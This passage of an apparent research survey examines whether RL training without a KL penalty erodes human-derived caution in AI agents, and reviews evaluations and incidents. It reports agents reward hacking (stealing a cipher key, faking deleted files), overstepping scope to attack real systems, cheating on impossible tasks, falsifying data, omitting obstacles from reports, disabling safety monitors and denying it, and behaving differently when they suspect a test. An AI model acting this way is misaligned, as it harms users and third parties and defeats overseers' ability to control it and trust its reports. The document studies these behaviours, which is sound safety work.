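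Agents need a further safeguard because the program that generates episodes and the program that trains the model can give slightly different probabilities for the same token. GLM-5's training on reasoning tasks ignores any token if one program's probability is more than twice the other's. In its agentic training, the two programs run at the same time, so the model's weights may change several times during a single long episode. The team records each token's probability when the agent writes it, and later ignores tokens whose probability has moved outside a fixed range. They also discard episodes that began under a version of the model that is too old.

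Ivison and colleagues had similar trouble with instability, which grew after about 10 turns with the terminal and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than 5 turns. They kept the model's final layer in higher numerical precision, sampled 32 episodes per task, and used DPPO, which ignores a token when the generating and training models differ too much on it. Lambert concludes that with long episodes the limiting problem is drift from the model that generated the data, rather than from the initial model. He describes regularisation as "coming back into vogue" in this form.

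None of these limits ties the policy to its starting point, because the policy they compare against changes with every round of sampling. If a token's probability rises by 28% each round, it goes from 1% to near certainty in about 19 rounds and from one in a million in about 56, while Ivison and colleagues trained for 500 steps.

DPPO allows even faster growth for rare tokens. It treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else, and measures the difference between the two models' probabilities for the sampled token. Ivison and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1. A token that goes from one in a million to 9% in one round stays under that threshold, although it has become 90,000 times more likely. Lambert notes that the ratio of probabilities becomes very large for unlikely tokens while the difference stays stable, which makes the difference better for keeping training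 steady. But the difference is worse for protecting the low probabilities that a human-derived prior would assign to things people hardly ever do. Small learning rates should keep actual changes far below the threshold in most rounds.

Even without a penalty, training can reinforce only the acts that the model samples, which gives some protection against shortcuts. Ivison and colleagues' recipe uses 8 tasks per step, 32 episodes per task and 500 steps, for a total of about 128,000 episodes. An act that the starting model performs once in a million episodes has only about a 12% chance of appearing in such a run. An act performed once in a hundred episodes would appear about 1,280 times even if training never made it more likely. The protection therefore shrinks as runs grow, and it is weakest for shortcuts that the pretrained model already takes fairly often.

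### References that move

Some recipes keep the penalty but update the reference model during training, a compromise between a fixed anchor and none. DeepSeekMath includes an iterative version of its training that does this. The reward model becomes less reliable as the policy improves, so the team retrains it on the policy's recent answers mixed with 10% of older data. The team then makes the current policy the new reference and continues training.

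Guo and colleagues also update the reference to the latest policy during training. The penalty still discourages sudden changes within each stage, but the policy can keep moving toward higher reward across stages, because repeated stages with a strong penalty have the same optimum as one stage with a weak penalty. *Scaling Up RL* also resets its reference.

A developer can also make the reference a running average of recent policies. If the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step, the starting model's weight in it falls to 0.7% after 500 steps. The reference then trails the policy by roughly a hundred steps, which helps against sudden collapse but does almost nothing to preserve the original prior.

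The GLM-5 team brings a reference model back at the end of training. GLM-5 goes through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agentic tasks, then for general conversation, and each stage can erode what earlier ones taught. In a final stage, the team takes saved copies of the model from earlier stages as teachers and samples answers from the current policy to the kinds of prompts on which each teacher trained. Each token's credit is

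ln[ teacher probability / policy probability ]

with no other reward. Raising this credit lowers the policy's divergence from the teacher, so the stage amounts to KL-penalised training with the reward removed. The team uses it to recover skills, and the teachers have themselves been through supervised fine-tuning and in some cases reinforcement learning. If one of them had learned to delete shared folders, this stage would help to preserve the habit.

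### Rewards that programs can check

Developers can more easily drop the penalty if outcome rewards are hard to exploit. Lambert argues that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. The DAPO team used a checkable reward, giving each answer +1 if it matched the known solution and −1 otherwise. Guo and colleagues used rule-based rewards for reasoning and warned that a policy may find shortcuts if a model assigns the reward. For tasks without a reliable signal, they had human annotators write training examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggested that stopping early like this has part of the effect of a penalty.

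The argument is strong for mathematics problems with a single numerical answer but weaker for terminal work, where someone has to write a test for each task. In a later version of their paper, Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to audit their original 14,601 generated tasks. It flagged 76.4% for tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9% for leaving the answer somewhere in the starting environment. It detected no problem in only 7.7%. The audit may have been too strict, but the team repaired more than 12,000 tasks and dropped about 1,000 in response.

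The KL result is harder to interpret because the team tried the penalty before the audit, when some of the training reward probably came from passing weak tests without doing the work. If a penalised run had lower reward, the model may have learned less about terminals or exploited fewer weak tests, and the training reward alone cannot show which.

In a light manual check of the finished 9-billion-parameter model, which was trained with no penalty, the team found two clear cases of reward hacking on a public benchmark. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but instead imported the secret key from the program's internals. It described this as cheating in its reasoning and submitted the solution anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it had to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored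 zero. The cases show that an agent trained on outcomes can destroy its user's files and try to hide the loss from the checker. They do not show that a penalty would have helped, because the team did not run a penalised model for comparison.

### What the anchor would contain now

A developer who wanted to restore a fixed reference would still have to choose a model, and current pretrained models are a less purely human source than GPT-3 was. Guo and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data. But they noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek-V3 may have learned from these indirectly.

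The GLM-5 team filtered AI-generated text out of some of its pretraining sources, but added synthetic records of agents at work before supervised fine-tuning. When the model acts as an agent in a terminal, those records may shape its prior more than any human-written text does. Whether the records make the model more careful depends on how the agents in them behaved, and a KL penalty would preserve those agents' habits just as it would preserve human ones.

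Some developers also see human habits as a limitation. Guo and colleagues argue that human-written solutions often omit explicit reflection and checking, and that imitating them can keep a model from finding better ways to reason. They present R1-Zero as a way for a model to explore reasoning "independent of human priors". This aim is reasonable for mathematics, where a wrong answer fails the check however the model reached it. The shared folder case is different because the habit of checking who owns a file does not raise the score.

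The GLM-5 team reintroduced human writing for a narrower purpose. They had observed that models trained only on model-generated responses become wordy and formulaic, so they added responses written by human experts to the general conversation stage as examples of style and quality. The earlier reinforcement learning for coding agents rewards outcomes and has no comparable human examples in its objective.

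## Measurements: how far models move when the penalty is dropped

Models trained without a penalty may still stay close to the original if reinforcement learning alone does not move them far. Several groups tested this by comparing models before and after outcome-based training. The models kept most of their older skills and changed only a small share of their token choices. However, a few different tokens were enough to change the results completely, and some models lost much of the variety in their answers.

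### Learning from the model's own samples

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make the best case for doing without the penalty. They argue that many policies can solve a new task, and that reinforcement learning tends to find the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty, and training made one pass over the prompts. For comparison, they trained copies of the model to imitate correct answers, written by DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry.

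After each run, the model was tested on six unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, general knowledge and programming. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while hardly changing scores on these benchmarks. Imitation achieved similar gains but lost much more of the older skills, especially in mathematics. Imitation also changed the networks' internal representations more. This was measured by comparing how similar random Wikipedia paragraphs were to one another in the original network's representations and in the trained network's. On this measure, where 1 means no change, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after imitation.

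One explanation is that imitation can pull a model toward text it would almost never write, while reinforcement learning only reweights text the model already produces. In a comparison of four training methods, the two that used the model's own samples forgot less, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

To test whether divergence explains forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of runs trained to completion, which would have taken too much compute with language models. They instead trained a three-layer network to recognise handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different policies could score perfectly. They measured forgetting as the loss of skill on clothing. A quadratic function of the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation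 in forgetting, compared with 71% in their language models.

They also calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence from the original network. Training a model to imitate those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that forgetting depends on the final policy, regardless of the algorithm used to reach it.

The figure of 0.96 is for KL(reference ‖ policy), the reverse of the usual penalty. The usual direction, KL(policy ‖ reference), did almost as well, at 0.93. But KL(reference ‖ policy) gives little weight to actions the reference almost never takes, so the measure that best predicts the loss of old skills can miss a dangerous new behavior.

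### What the convergence proof assumes

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for pass/fail rewards. In their idealised training, each round discards the policy's failed outputs and fits the policy to the rest. Repeating this leads to the policy closest to the original among those that always pass. The proof assumes that the policies belong to a mathematically convenient family and that each round's fit is nearly complete. They acknowledge that neural networks generally fall outside that family.

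Since every policy that always passes earns the same reward, any preference for the nearest one must come from the path that training takes. Ordinary gradient steps can take a different path from the one in the proof, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each output, and a larger number makes that output more probable. Gradient ascent on the pass rate raises each number at a speed of

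probability(y) × [ reward(y) − pass rate ]

The term in brackets is the same for two passing answers, so the more common answer gains probability faster. In Dymetman's example with five outputs, the most common passing answer makes up 44% of the pretrained model's passes, but about 80% once these gradient steps have raised the pass rate to 99%. Language models share parameters across outputs, so their paths will differ, but the calculation shows that training a model on its own samples does not guarantee the smallest possible change.

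Even the policy described in the proof could behave badly. If the family of policies is unrestricted, that policy is the pretrained model conditioned on success, and the conditioned model cheats 99.9% of the time on the hard programming task.

### A weaker link between divergence and forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets much less than imitation, but with a looser connection between forgetting and KL. They trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following formatting instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Each run made two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 examples. They then tested the models on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety benchmarks.

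The 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 60 percentage points on Countdown from reinforcement learning and lost nothing on average elsewhere. When trained to imitate a larger model's answers, it gained 26 points on Countdown and lost 36 elsewhere. In a test of general conversation, its win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6% to zero after imitation training on Countdown, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

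Across their models, methods and tasks, the Pearson correlation between KL(reference ‖ policy) and forgetting was 0.52. This isn't directly comparable with the R² of 0.96, but squaring it gives 0.27, the share of the variation that a straight line would explain. The table shows some of the cases behind the weaker result.

| Model | Training | KL on the new task | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
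| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Imitation of its own correct answers, general knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| Llama, 1 billion | Imitation of its own correct answers, general knowledge | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
| Llama, 1 billion | Imitation of a larger model's answers, general knowledge | 48.4 | 28.9 points |
| Llama, 1 billion | Reinforcement learning, Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 points |

The last model moved furthest by this measure but lost nothing. Comparing tasks may exaggerate the discrepancy, since every method produced large divergences on Countdown. But even among the Llama models trained on general knowledge, the one that moved further forgot less.

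Chen and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty of β = 0.05. Removing the penalty hardly changed the tradeoff between learning and forgetting, except for Llama models trained on formatting instructions. The penalty was weak, since at that β one standard deviation of reward in GRPO offsets about 20 nats of KL. Their experiment shows that short training runs can preserve other skills without a penalty of the usual size, but a much stronger penalty might still make a difference.

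Their simulations suggest when this protection might fail. They represented a model as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, and moved the second toward a target. Training that resembled reinforcement learning left the old curve almost intact when the target was fairly near, but began to damage it as the target moved further away. Long agentic training may require behaviour much further from the starting model than a number puzzle does, but a simulation this simple cannot show how far a real model can move before its old knowledge is damaged.

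### Few tokens change, but they decide the outcome

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable answers. One version used DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other used SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe. The team had each trained model work on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, then compared its next-token probabilities with the pretrained model's at every position in the same text.

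The DAPO model's probabilities were almost identical to the pretrained model's at more than 83% of positions, and the SimpleRL model's were at more than 98%. Imitation training changed many more positions. After reinforcement learning, the differences tended to be largest near the beginning of an answer, where the model chooses an approach, and rose again slightly near the end.

The team then tested how much these few changes mattered. They let the pretrained model write an answer but took the trained model's token wherever the two models disagreed strongly. They also did the reverse, putting the pretrained model's tokens into the trained model's answer. The table gives the results for AIME 2024, counting only swaps that changed the token.

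| Trained model | Direction of the swap | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained tokens into pretrained text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Pretrained tokens into trained text | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained tokens into pretrained text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Pretrained tokens into trained text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

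Changing one token in 20 was enough to remove everything the model had learned from SimpleRL. Many of the swapped tokens looked equally reasonable to a human reader, but they changed the direction of the rest of the answer.

A few changed tokens can also add up to a large divergence. Suppose training raises a token's probability from 1/3 in the pretrained model to 1 at each of 38 positions. The divergence at each position is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, for a total of about 42 nats. Averaged over the roughly 1,000 tokens of a SimpleRL answer, this is only 0.04 nats per token, but the total is about three times the divergence needed for a policy to go from taking an action one time in a million to always taking it.

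At positions with large changes, the trained models mostly chose among tokens that the pretrained model already considered likely. The trained model's first choice was among the pretrained model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. This is some evidence against the worry that reinforcement learning invents completely alien behaviour, but training could still cause the shared folder problem. If the pretrained model ranks the folder's name third at the point where the command needs a path, training can make the careless command routine by changing that one token, and the rest of the session may look exactly as a human-derived prior would predict.

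### Fewer different answers

A model can become more accurate on its first attempt while losing solutions it used to find occasionally. Researchers look for this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) reports that Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on verifiable rewards beat their pretrained versions when k is small but fall behind when k reaches the tens or hundreds. The pattern appeared with six reinforcement learning algorithms and in models with 7 billion parameters or more. Sampling more randomly from the trained models narrowed the gap but did not close it.

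An invented example shows how the two curves can cross. Suppose a pretrained model solves half the problems 30% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to 0.1%. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate triples, from 16% to about 48%. With 100 attempts, the pretrained model solves about 93% of the problems and the trained model only 55%, a decline that measuring only first attempts would miss.

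*What pass@k Cannot Measure* argues that even a better pass@k cannot show that training preserved what the starting model could do, and recommends comparing the trained model directly with the starting one. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made such a comparison at each stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of open 7-billion-parameter models whose developers published intermediate versions. They sampled 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, using a separate network that represents sentences as points in space.

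The "Think" and "Instruct" routes both went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), and then reinforcement learning. A third route, "RL-Zero", applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. The Think route imitated about 2.3 million reasoning records from two AI models. The Instruct route started from the fine-tuned Think model and drew on more varied sources. For reinforcement learning, the Think route used about 105,000 prompts and a version of GRPO with no KL penalty, and the Instruct route used the same method. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

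| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | Single stage | 93% |

Most of the loss therefore came before reinforcement learning. A penalty toward the fine-tuned Think model would have held the policy near a model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and preserved the tendencies of two AI teachers. Using the pretrained model as the reference would at least have favoured the earlier variety, though it would also have penalized much of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

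RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence than it looks that training on one's own samples preserves the prior, because the RL-Zero models had learned little on at least one benchmark. On a set of school mathematics problems, their first-attempt accuracy was between 49% and 61%, against 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for Think. Some of the diversity they kept may reflect how little they had changed. Results also differed between tasks, which the average doesn't show. In the Instruct route, the reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the original diversity on the same mathematics problems, probably because one solution method dominates.

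Some loss of diversity is an improvement, since a model that makes fewer mistakes also produces fewer different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues excluded this effect by measuring diversity among correct answers only. About 83% of the decline remained on a test of formatting instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems.

Diversity fell most on the tasks closest to a human-derived prior. On PRISM, which collects people's questions about contested values, the Think model's diversity fell by 78%. In creative writing, the stories became more alike in meaning (diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20) but more varied in wording (from 0.23 to 0.80). A model acting as judge chose them over the pretrained model's stories in over 97% of comparisons, so a developer who checked only quality and vocabulary would have missed the loss.

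### Longer reasoning text

Outcome-based training scores the final answer, so the reasoning can change in any way that doesn't make the answer worse. Length is the easiest change to measure. In *FIPO* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team started from the pretrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which had no earlier training on long synthetic reasoning, and used DAPO's public training data. Average reasoning length grew from about 4,000 tokens with DAPO to more than 10,000 with the team's new method, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to a peak of 58%.

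The method uses changes in the policy as useful information, whereas a KL penalty would penalize them. It adjusts the credit for each token according to how much the latest update raised or lowered the probability of the text that follows. The comparison is with the policy just before the update, so it doesn't involve the pretrained model. An early version became unstable at about step 70, when the policy changed abruptly and its answers became much shorter. The team fixed this by ignoring tokens whose probability had risen too sharply.

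*FIPO* reports accuracy and length, which are weak evidence of whether a person could still follow the reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before measuring diversity, so their results cover only final answers. The token comparisons in *Sparse but Critical* cover reasoning and suggest that most tokens are ones the pretrained model would have chosen at the same point.

However, these comparisons use the trained model's own text as context. Once a passage has become strange, a pretrained model will usually predict more of the same, because it has learned to match whatever comes before. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher probably benefited from the same effect. A page of reasoning could therefore agree with the pretrained model at nearly every token and still be something no person would write. Detecting this would require scoring whole passages, for example by testing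 whether readers can follow them or by measuring how often the pretrained model produces anything similar from the original prompt.

### Do dispositions survive?

The benchmarks in these studies mostly test skills, though a few come closer to testing character. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests because fine-tuning often damages safe behaviour. The average loss over all their unrelated tests was close to zero in most of the reinforcement learning runs. Shenfeld and colleagues included a test of whether models repeat common human misconceptions. Both groups report averages over several tests, so a loss on one test might not be visible in the average.

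Their starting models had also gone through instruction tuning. The safe behaviour that survived may have come from that stage, so its survival is weak evidence about dispositions learned from human text. To isolate those dispositions, researchers could pretrain two models on data that differ in one respect, such as how often people in the text check before deleting files, then give both the same reinforcement learning and see whether they still behave differently. Karouzos and colleagues' parallel routes have a similar design, but they all start from one pretrained model and vary only the later training.

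The training runs were also small or short compared with those for frontier agents.

| Study | Model size | Training | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | 3 billion parameters | One pass over the prompts | Scores on older benchmarks |
| Chen and colleagues | 1 to 8 billion | Two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 examples | Scores on other tasks, including safety |
| *Sparse but Critical* | 32 billion in the main tests | DAPO and SimpleRL on verifiable answers | Token probabilities in mathematics answers |
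| Karouzos and colleagues | 7 billion | About 105,000 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage | Variety among final answers |
| *FIPO* | 32 billion | DAPO's public data | Accuracy and length of reasoning |

Shenfeld and colleagues say that the link between divergence and forgetting remains untested at frontier scale. Even their tool-use task only checked text, with a program comparing the tool call the model wrote to the correct one. The model did not have to deal with the consequences of a bad call.

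## Observation: how heavily trained agents treat consequences nobody mentioned

Frontier agents act on files, accounts and messages that belong to someone, which the models in the smaller experiments rarely did. Developers and outside testers now publish figures on how often these agents cause harm that no one asked for. An agent may leave a shared folder alone because of a habit learned from human text or because later training penalised deletions, and the figures rarely show which.

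Counting such harms requires first deciding what the user asked for. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, defines an outcome as unintended if the user did not request it, a careful and competent agent could have finished without it, and it violates an ordinary safety expectation. The outcome must also come from a plausible misreading of the task or from excessive use of the control the user delegated. Deleting temporary files a task generated may be part of the job, but deleting unrelated files in the same directory is not. The careless plan in the disk example meets all these conditions. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) covers agents that operate a whole computer. Their unintended acts include messaging the wrong person and reorganising data in a way that breaks whatever depended on it.

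Users rarely list off-limits actions, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so an agent has to infer the limits from context. It can finish the task and still do damage by taking unapproved steps toward the goal.

### When somebody states the limit

Testers can check whether an agent takes care unprompted by running the same task with and without a sentence about limits. A good system administrator would avoid a colleague's folder in both cases.

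*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios, with about 7,500 runs across four agent products and six underlying models. Each task was harmless and authorised, and the testers counted actions that nobody had requested. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, took no such actions when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but the rate was 17.1% when the testers removed that statement. Rates were also substantially higher in products that let agents run freely than in one that asks before continuing.

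The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a similar effect in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises the test. Astra worked on difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the tools, so Astra could not reach any real system. It attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

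The effect also appears in cheating and falsification. According to the website All Things How, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that had no honest solution, and on 12.5% when instructed not to. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on AI welfare. Astra falsified some data labels in the ordinary version, but none when told what harm inaccurate data would cause.

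| Conduct | Model or product | Limit or harm not stated | Limit or harm stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions in coding tasks | Claude Code | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Attacks outside the exercise | GPT-6 Astra | 60 of 499 | 2 of 500 |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Falsified data labels | GPT-6 Astra | 17 of 10,000 | 0 of 20,000 |

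The agents could evidently recognise the limit or the harm, since adding a sentence or two to the prompt changed what they did. Most runs without the addition did not involve the conduct testers were counting, including about 83% of Claude Code's and 88% of Astra's in the AISI test, so the agents show some restraint unprompted. Whether Claude Code's 17.1% rate reflects less care than people would take depends on how often people would overstep in the same tasks, and changing the prompt cannot show that.

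Claude Opus 4.7 follows an instruction against cheating much better than Opus 4.6 did, but its behavior without the instruction is unchanged. Training can evidently make a model better at following stated rules without making it more careful about unstated ones.

A pretrained model would probably respond to the sentence too, because people in its training text often follow a rule they have just read. An agent could therefore be sensitive to the sentence and still have an intact human-derived prior. The rate without the sentence is the better test of whether that prior still restrains the agent.

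### Destructive acts in office work and coding

OpenAI also tests its models in realistic workplace applications, such as email, web browsing, project management and sales. The instructions are deliberately ambiguous and the permissions complex, but every task can be completed safely. In some runs the agent also received a confirmation policy specifying when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

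| Outcome | Sol | Sol with policy | Astra | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Security weakening | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

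Some categories have a higher rate than the total, so they evidently cover different sets of tasks. The card does not give the number of trials, which matters most for the rates of zero. An agent that destroys something once in 1,000 tasks on average has a 37% chance of destroying nothing in 1,000 trials. For Sol, the written policy alone removed more than half of the misaligned outcomes and all the destructive ones that the tests found. It changed much less for Astra, which started from a far lower rate.

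For a second measurement, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had both models write a new one while another language model simulated the tools. A monitor then rated the misalignment in each new turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

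Astra received 34 level 3 flags, about one per 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73, about one per 740. A user who assigned 30 such tasks a day would encounter a level 3 act about every 53 days with Astra and every 25 days with Sol. Flags at levels 1 and 2 fell from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although flags for searching for credentials became more frequent.

The earlier formula for a single act gives a divergence of about 0.0003 nats per task for a policy that moves from Astra's level 3 rate to Sol's. A change that doubles the number of serious complaints would therefore add almost nothing to a KL penalty.

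In one of Astra's level 3 cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it used a service's secret key to read workplace messages. In another, it gave an automated helper much broader permissions than the job required. OpenAI attributes this kind of behavior mostly to eagerness to finish the task and to "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". A careful administrator, by contrast, leaves a folder of unknown ownership alone until someone confirms that it can be deleted.

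On long tasks, this method's rates leave out problems that a model would create through its own earlier choices, because every rewritten turn starts from a situation that earlier agents had reached.

### Asking, and then going ahead

People who are unsure whether they may do something often ask and wait for an answer. In AISI's simulated exercises, Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, it had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. OpenAI's summary does not give the denominators for these percentages. In a subset of runs especially likely to lead to violations, Astra considered the scope of the exercise in every run but often violated it anyway.

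An agent may ask for permission in several sentences and then go ahead without an answer in one command. It can therefore write much like a careful person and still not wait, though waiting is the part of the habit that protects other people.

OpenAI also tested what agents do when something blocks them. In low-stakes cases where the environment returned a warning or denied access, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, both at maximum reasoning effort. In a separate test, after a second model rejected an action as unsafe, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had ended.

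The strongest contrast came from extremely difficult hacking exercises in which OpenAI planted an easier target outside the assigned one. An agent could get the answer by attacking this second target, which it had no permission to do. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs.

Sol's result resembles the calculation for the hard programming task, where honest solutions are so rare that most successes are cheats. Astra failed honestly in nearly 99% of runs, so heavy training does not always lead to cheating. OpenAI cautions that the test used only two planted services and gives limited evidence about other tasks.

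### A model withheld over its scope

Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra that it had meant to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not always disclose what it had done when OpenAI tested it, and that it tended to exceed its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (The Free Press Journal) reports that it also did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations.

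NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* quotes Jain on the same model's gains against "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. Outcome-based training could plausibly produce both changes, because it rewards an agent for persisting and contains no term for stopping at the edge of its task. But this is an inference, since Jain describes the model's behavior and not its cause.

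OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly agentic ones, but is more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. A user who relies on such a report may not learn that the agent ran into a problem.

### Incidents on real systems

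In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents left their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In October, two OpenAI agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs, and one of them denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

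The frequency of such events depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe as the four. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but the search deliberately included many kinds of transcript, and an agent with no route to a real system could not have caused an incident.

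In July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test run by AISI, but the attack failed. When Anthropic later restarted the model many times from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even when told that its target was a real person unrelated to the test. It often acknowledged the possible harm before continuing.

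This is a clear counterexample to the pattern in the prompt comparisons, where stating the limit or the harm was usually enough. The other models attacked less often, so the situation alone did not force the attack. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 had rated the model's behaviour as better than that of most earlier Claude models, while noting that it "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions". A model can behave well on average across many tests and still behave badly very often in one kind of situation.

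### Other explanations for the same conduct

Most developers do not disclose whether they used a KL penalty, so none of these rates can be assigned to a recipe with or without one. Safety training also makes the rates harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits Astra's progress to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning. OpenAI also strengthened its alignment training after the Hugging Face attack. The pretraining change alters the prior and the grading change alters the reward, so Astra's better conduct could come from either.

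OpenAI says that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions, so an agent's restraint toward them is weak evidence that human habits survived. From Sol to Astra, the rate on the planted targets fell from 55.4% to zero, while serious flags in the replayed coding tasks fell by about half. Training that suppresses familiar kinds of violation would produce this pattern, but so would a real gain in judgement if the remaining cases in ordinary coding are harder to judge.

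More capable agents also get more dangerous work. Even a careless model would pass a test of whether it breaks into a system if it lacked the skill to do so. The hacking exercises ran without the usual cyber safeguards, and OpenAI chose the hardest tasks for its planted-target test, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

The pretrained model may be careless in these settings too. Accounts of hacking contests often praise contestants who found a route the organisers had not intended, and contestants can assume that everything they can reach is part of the game. A model told it is in a simulation may assume the same. AISI found that Mythos 5's reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated. A KL penalty that keeps an agent close to a model trained on such accounts might preserve this assumption.

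Agents may also behave differently in tests than they do at work. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model mentioned this possibility in its reasoning, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned the possibility in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are little evidence about the model's alignment either way.

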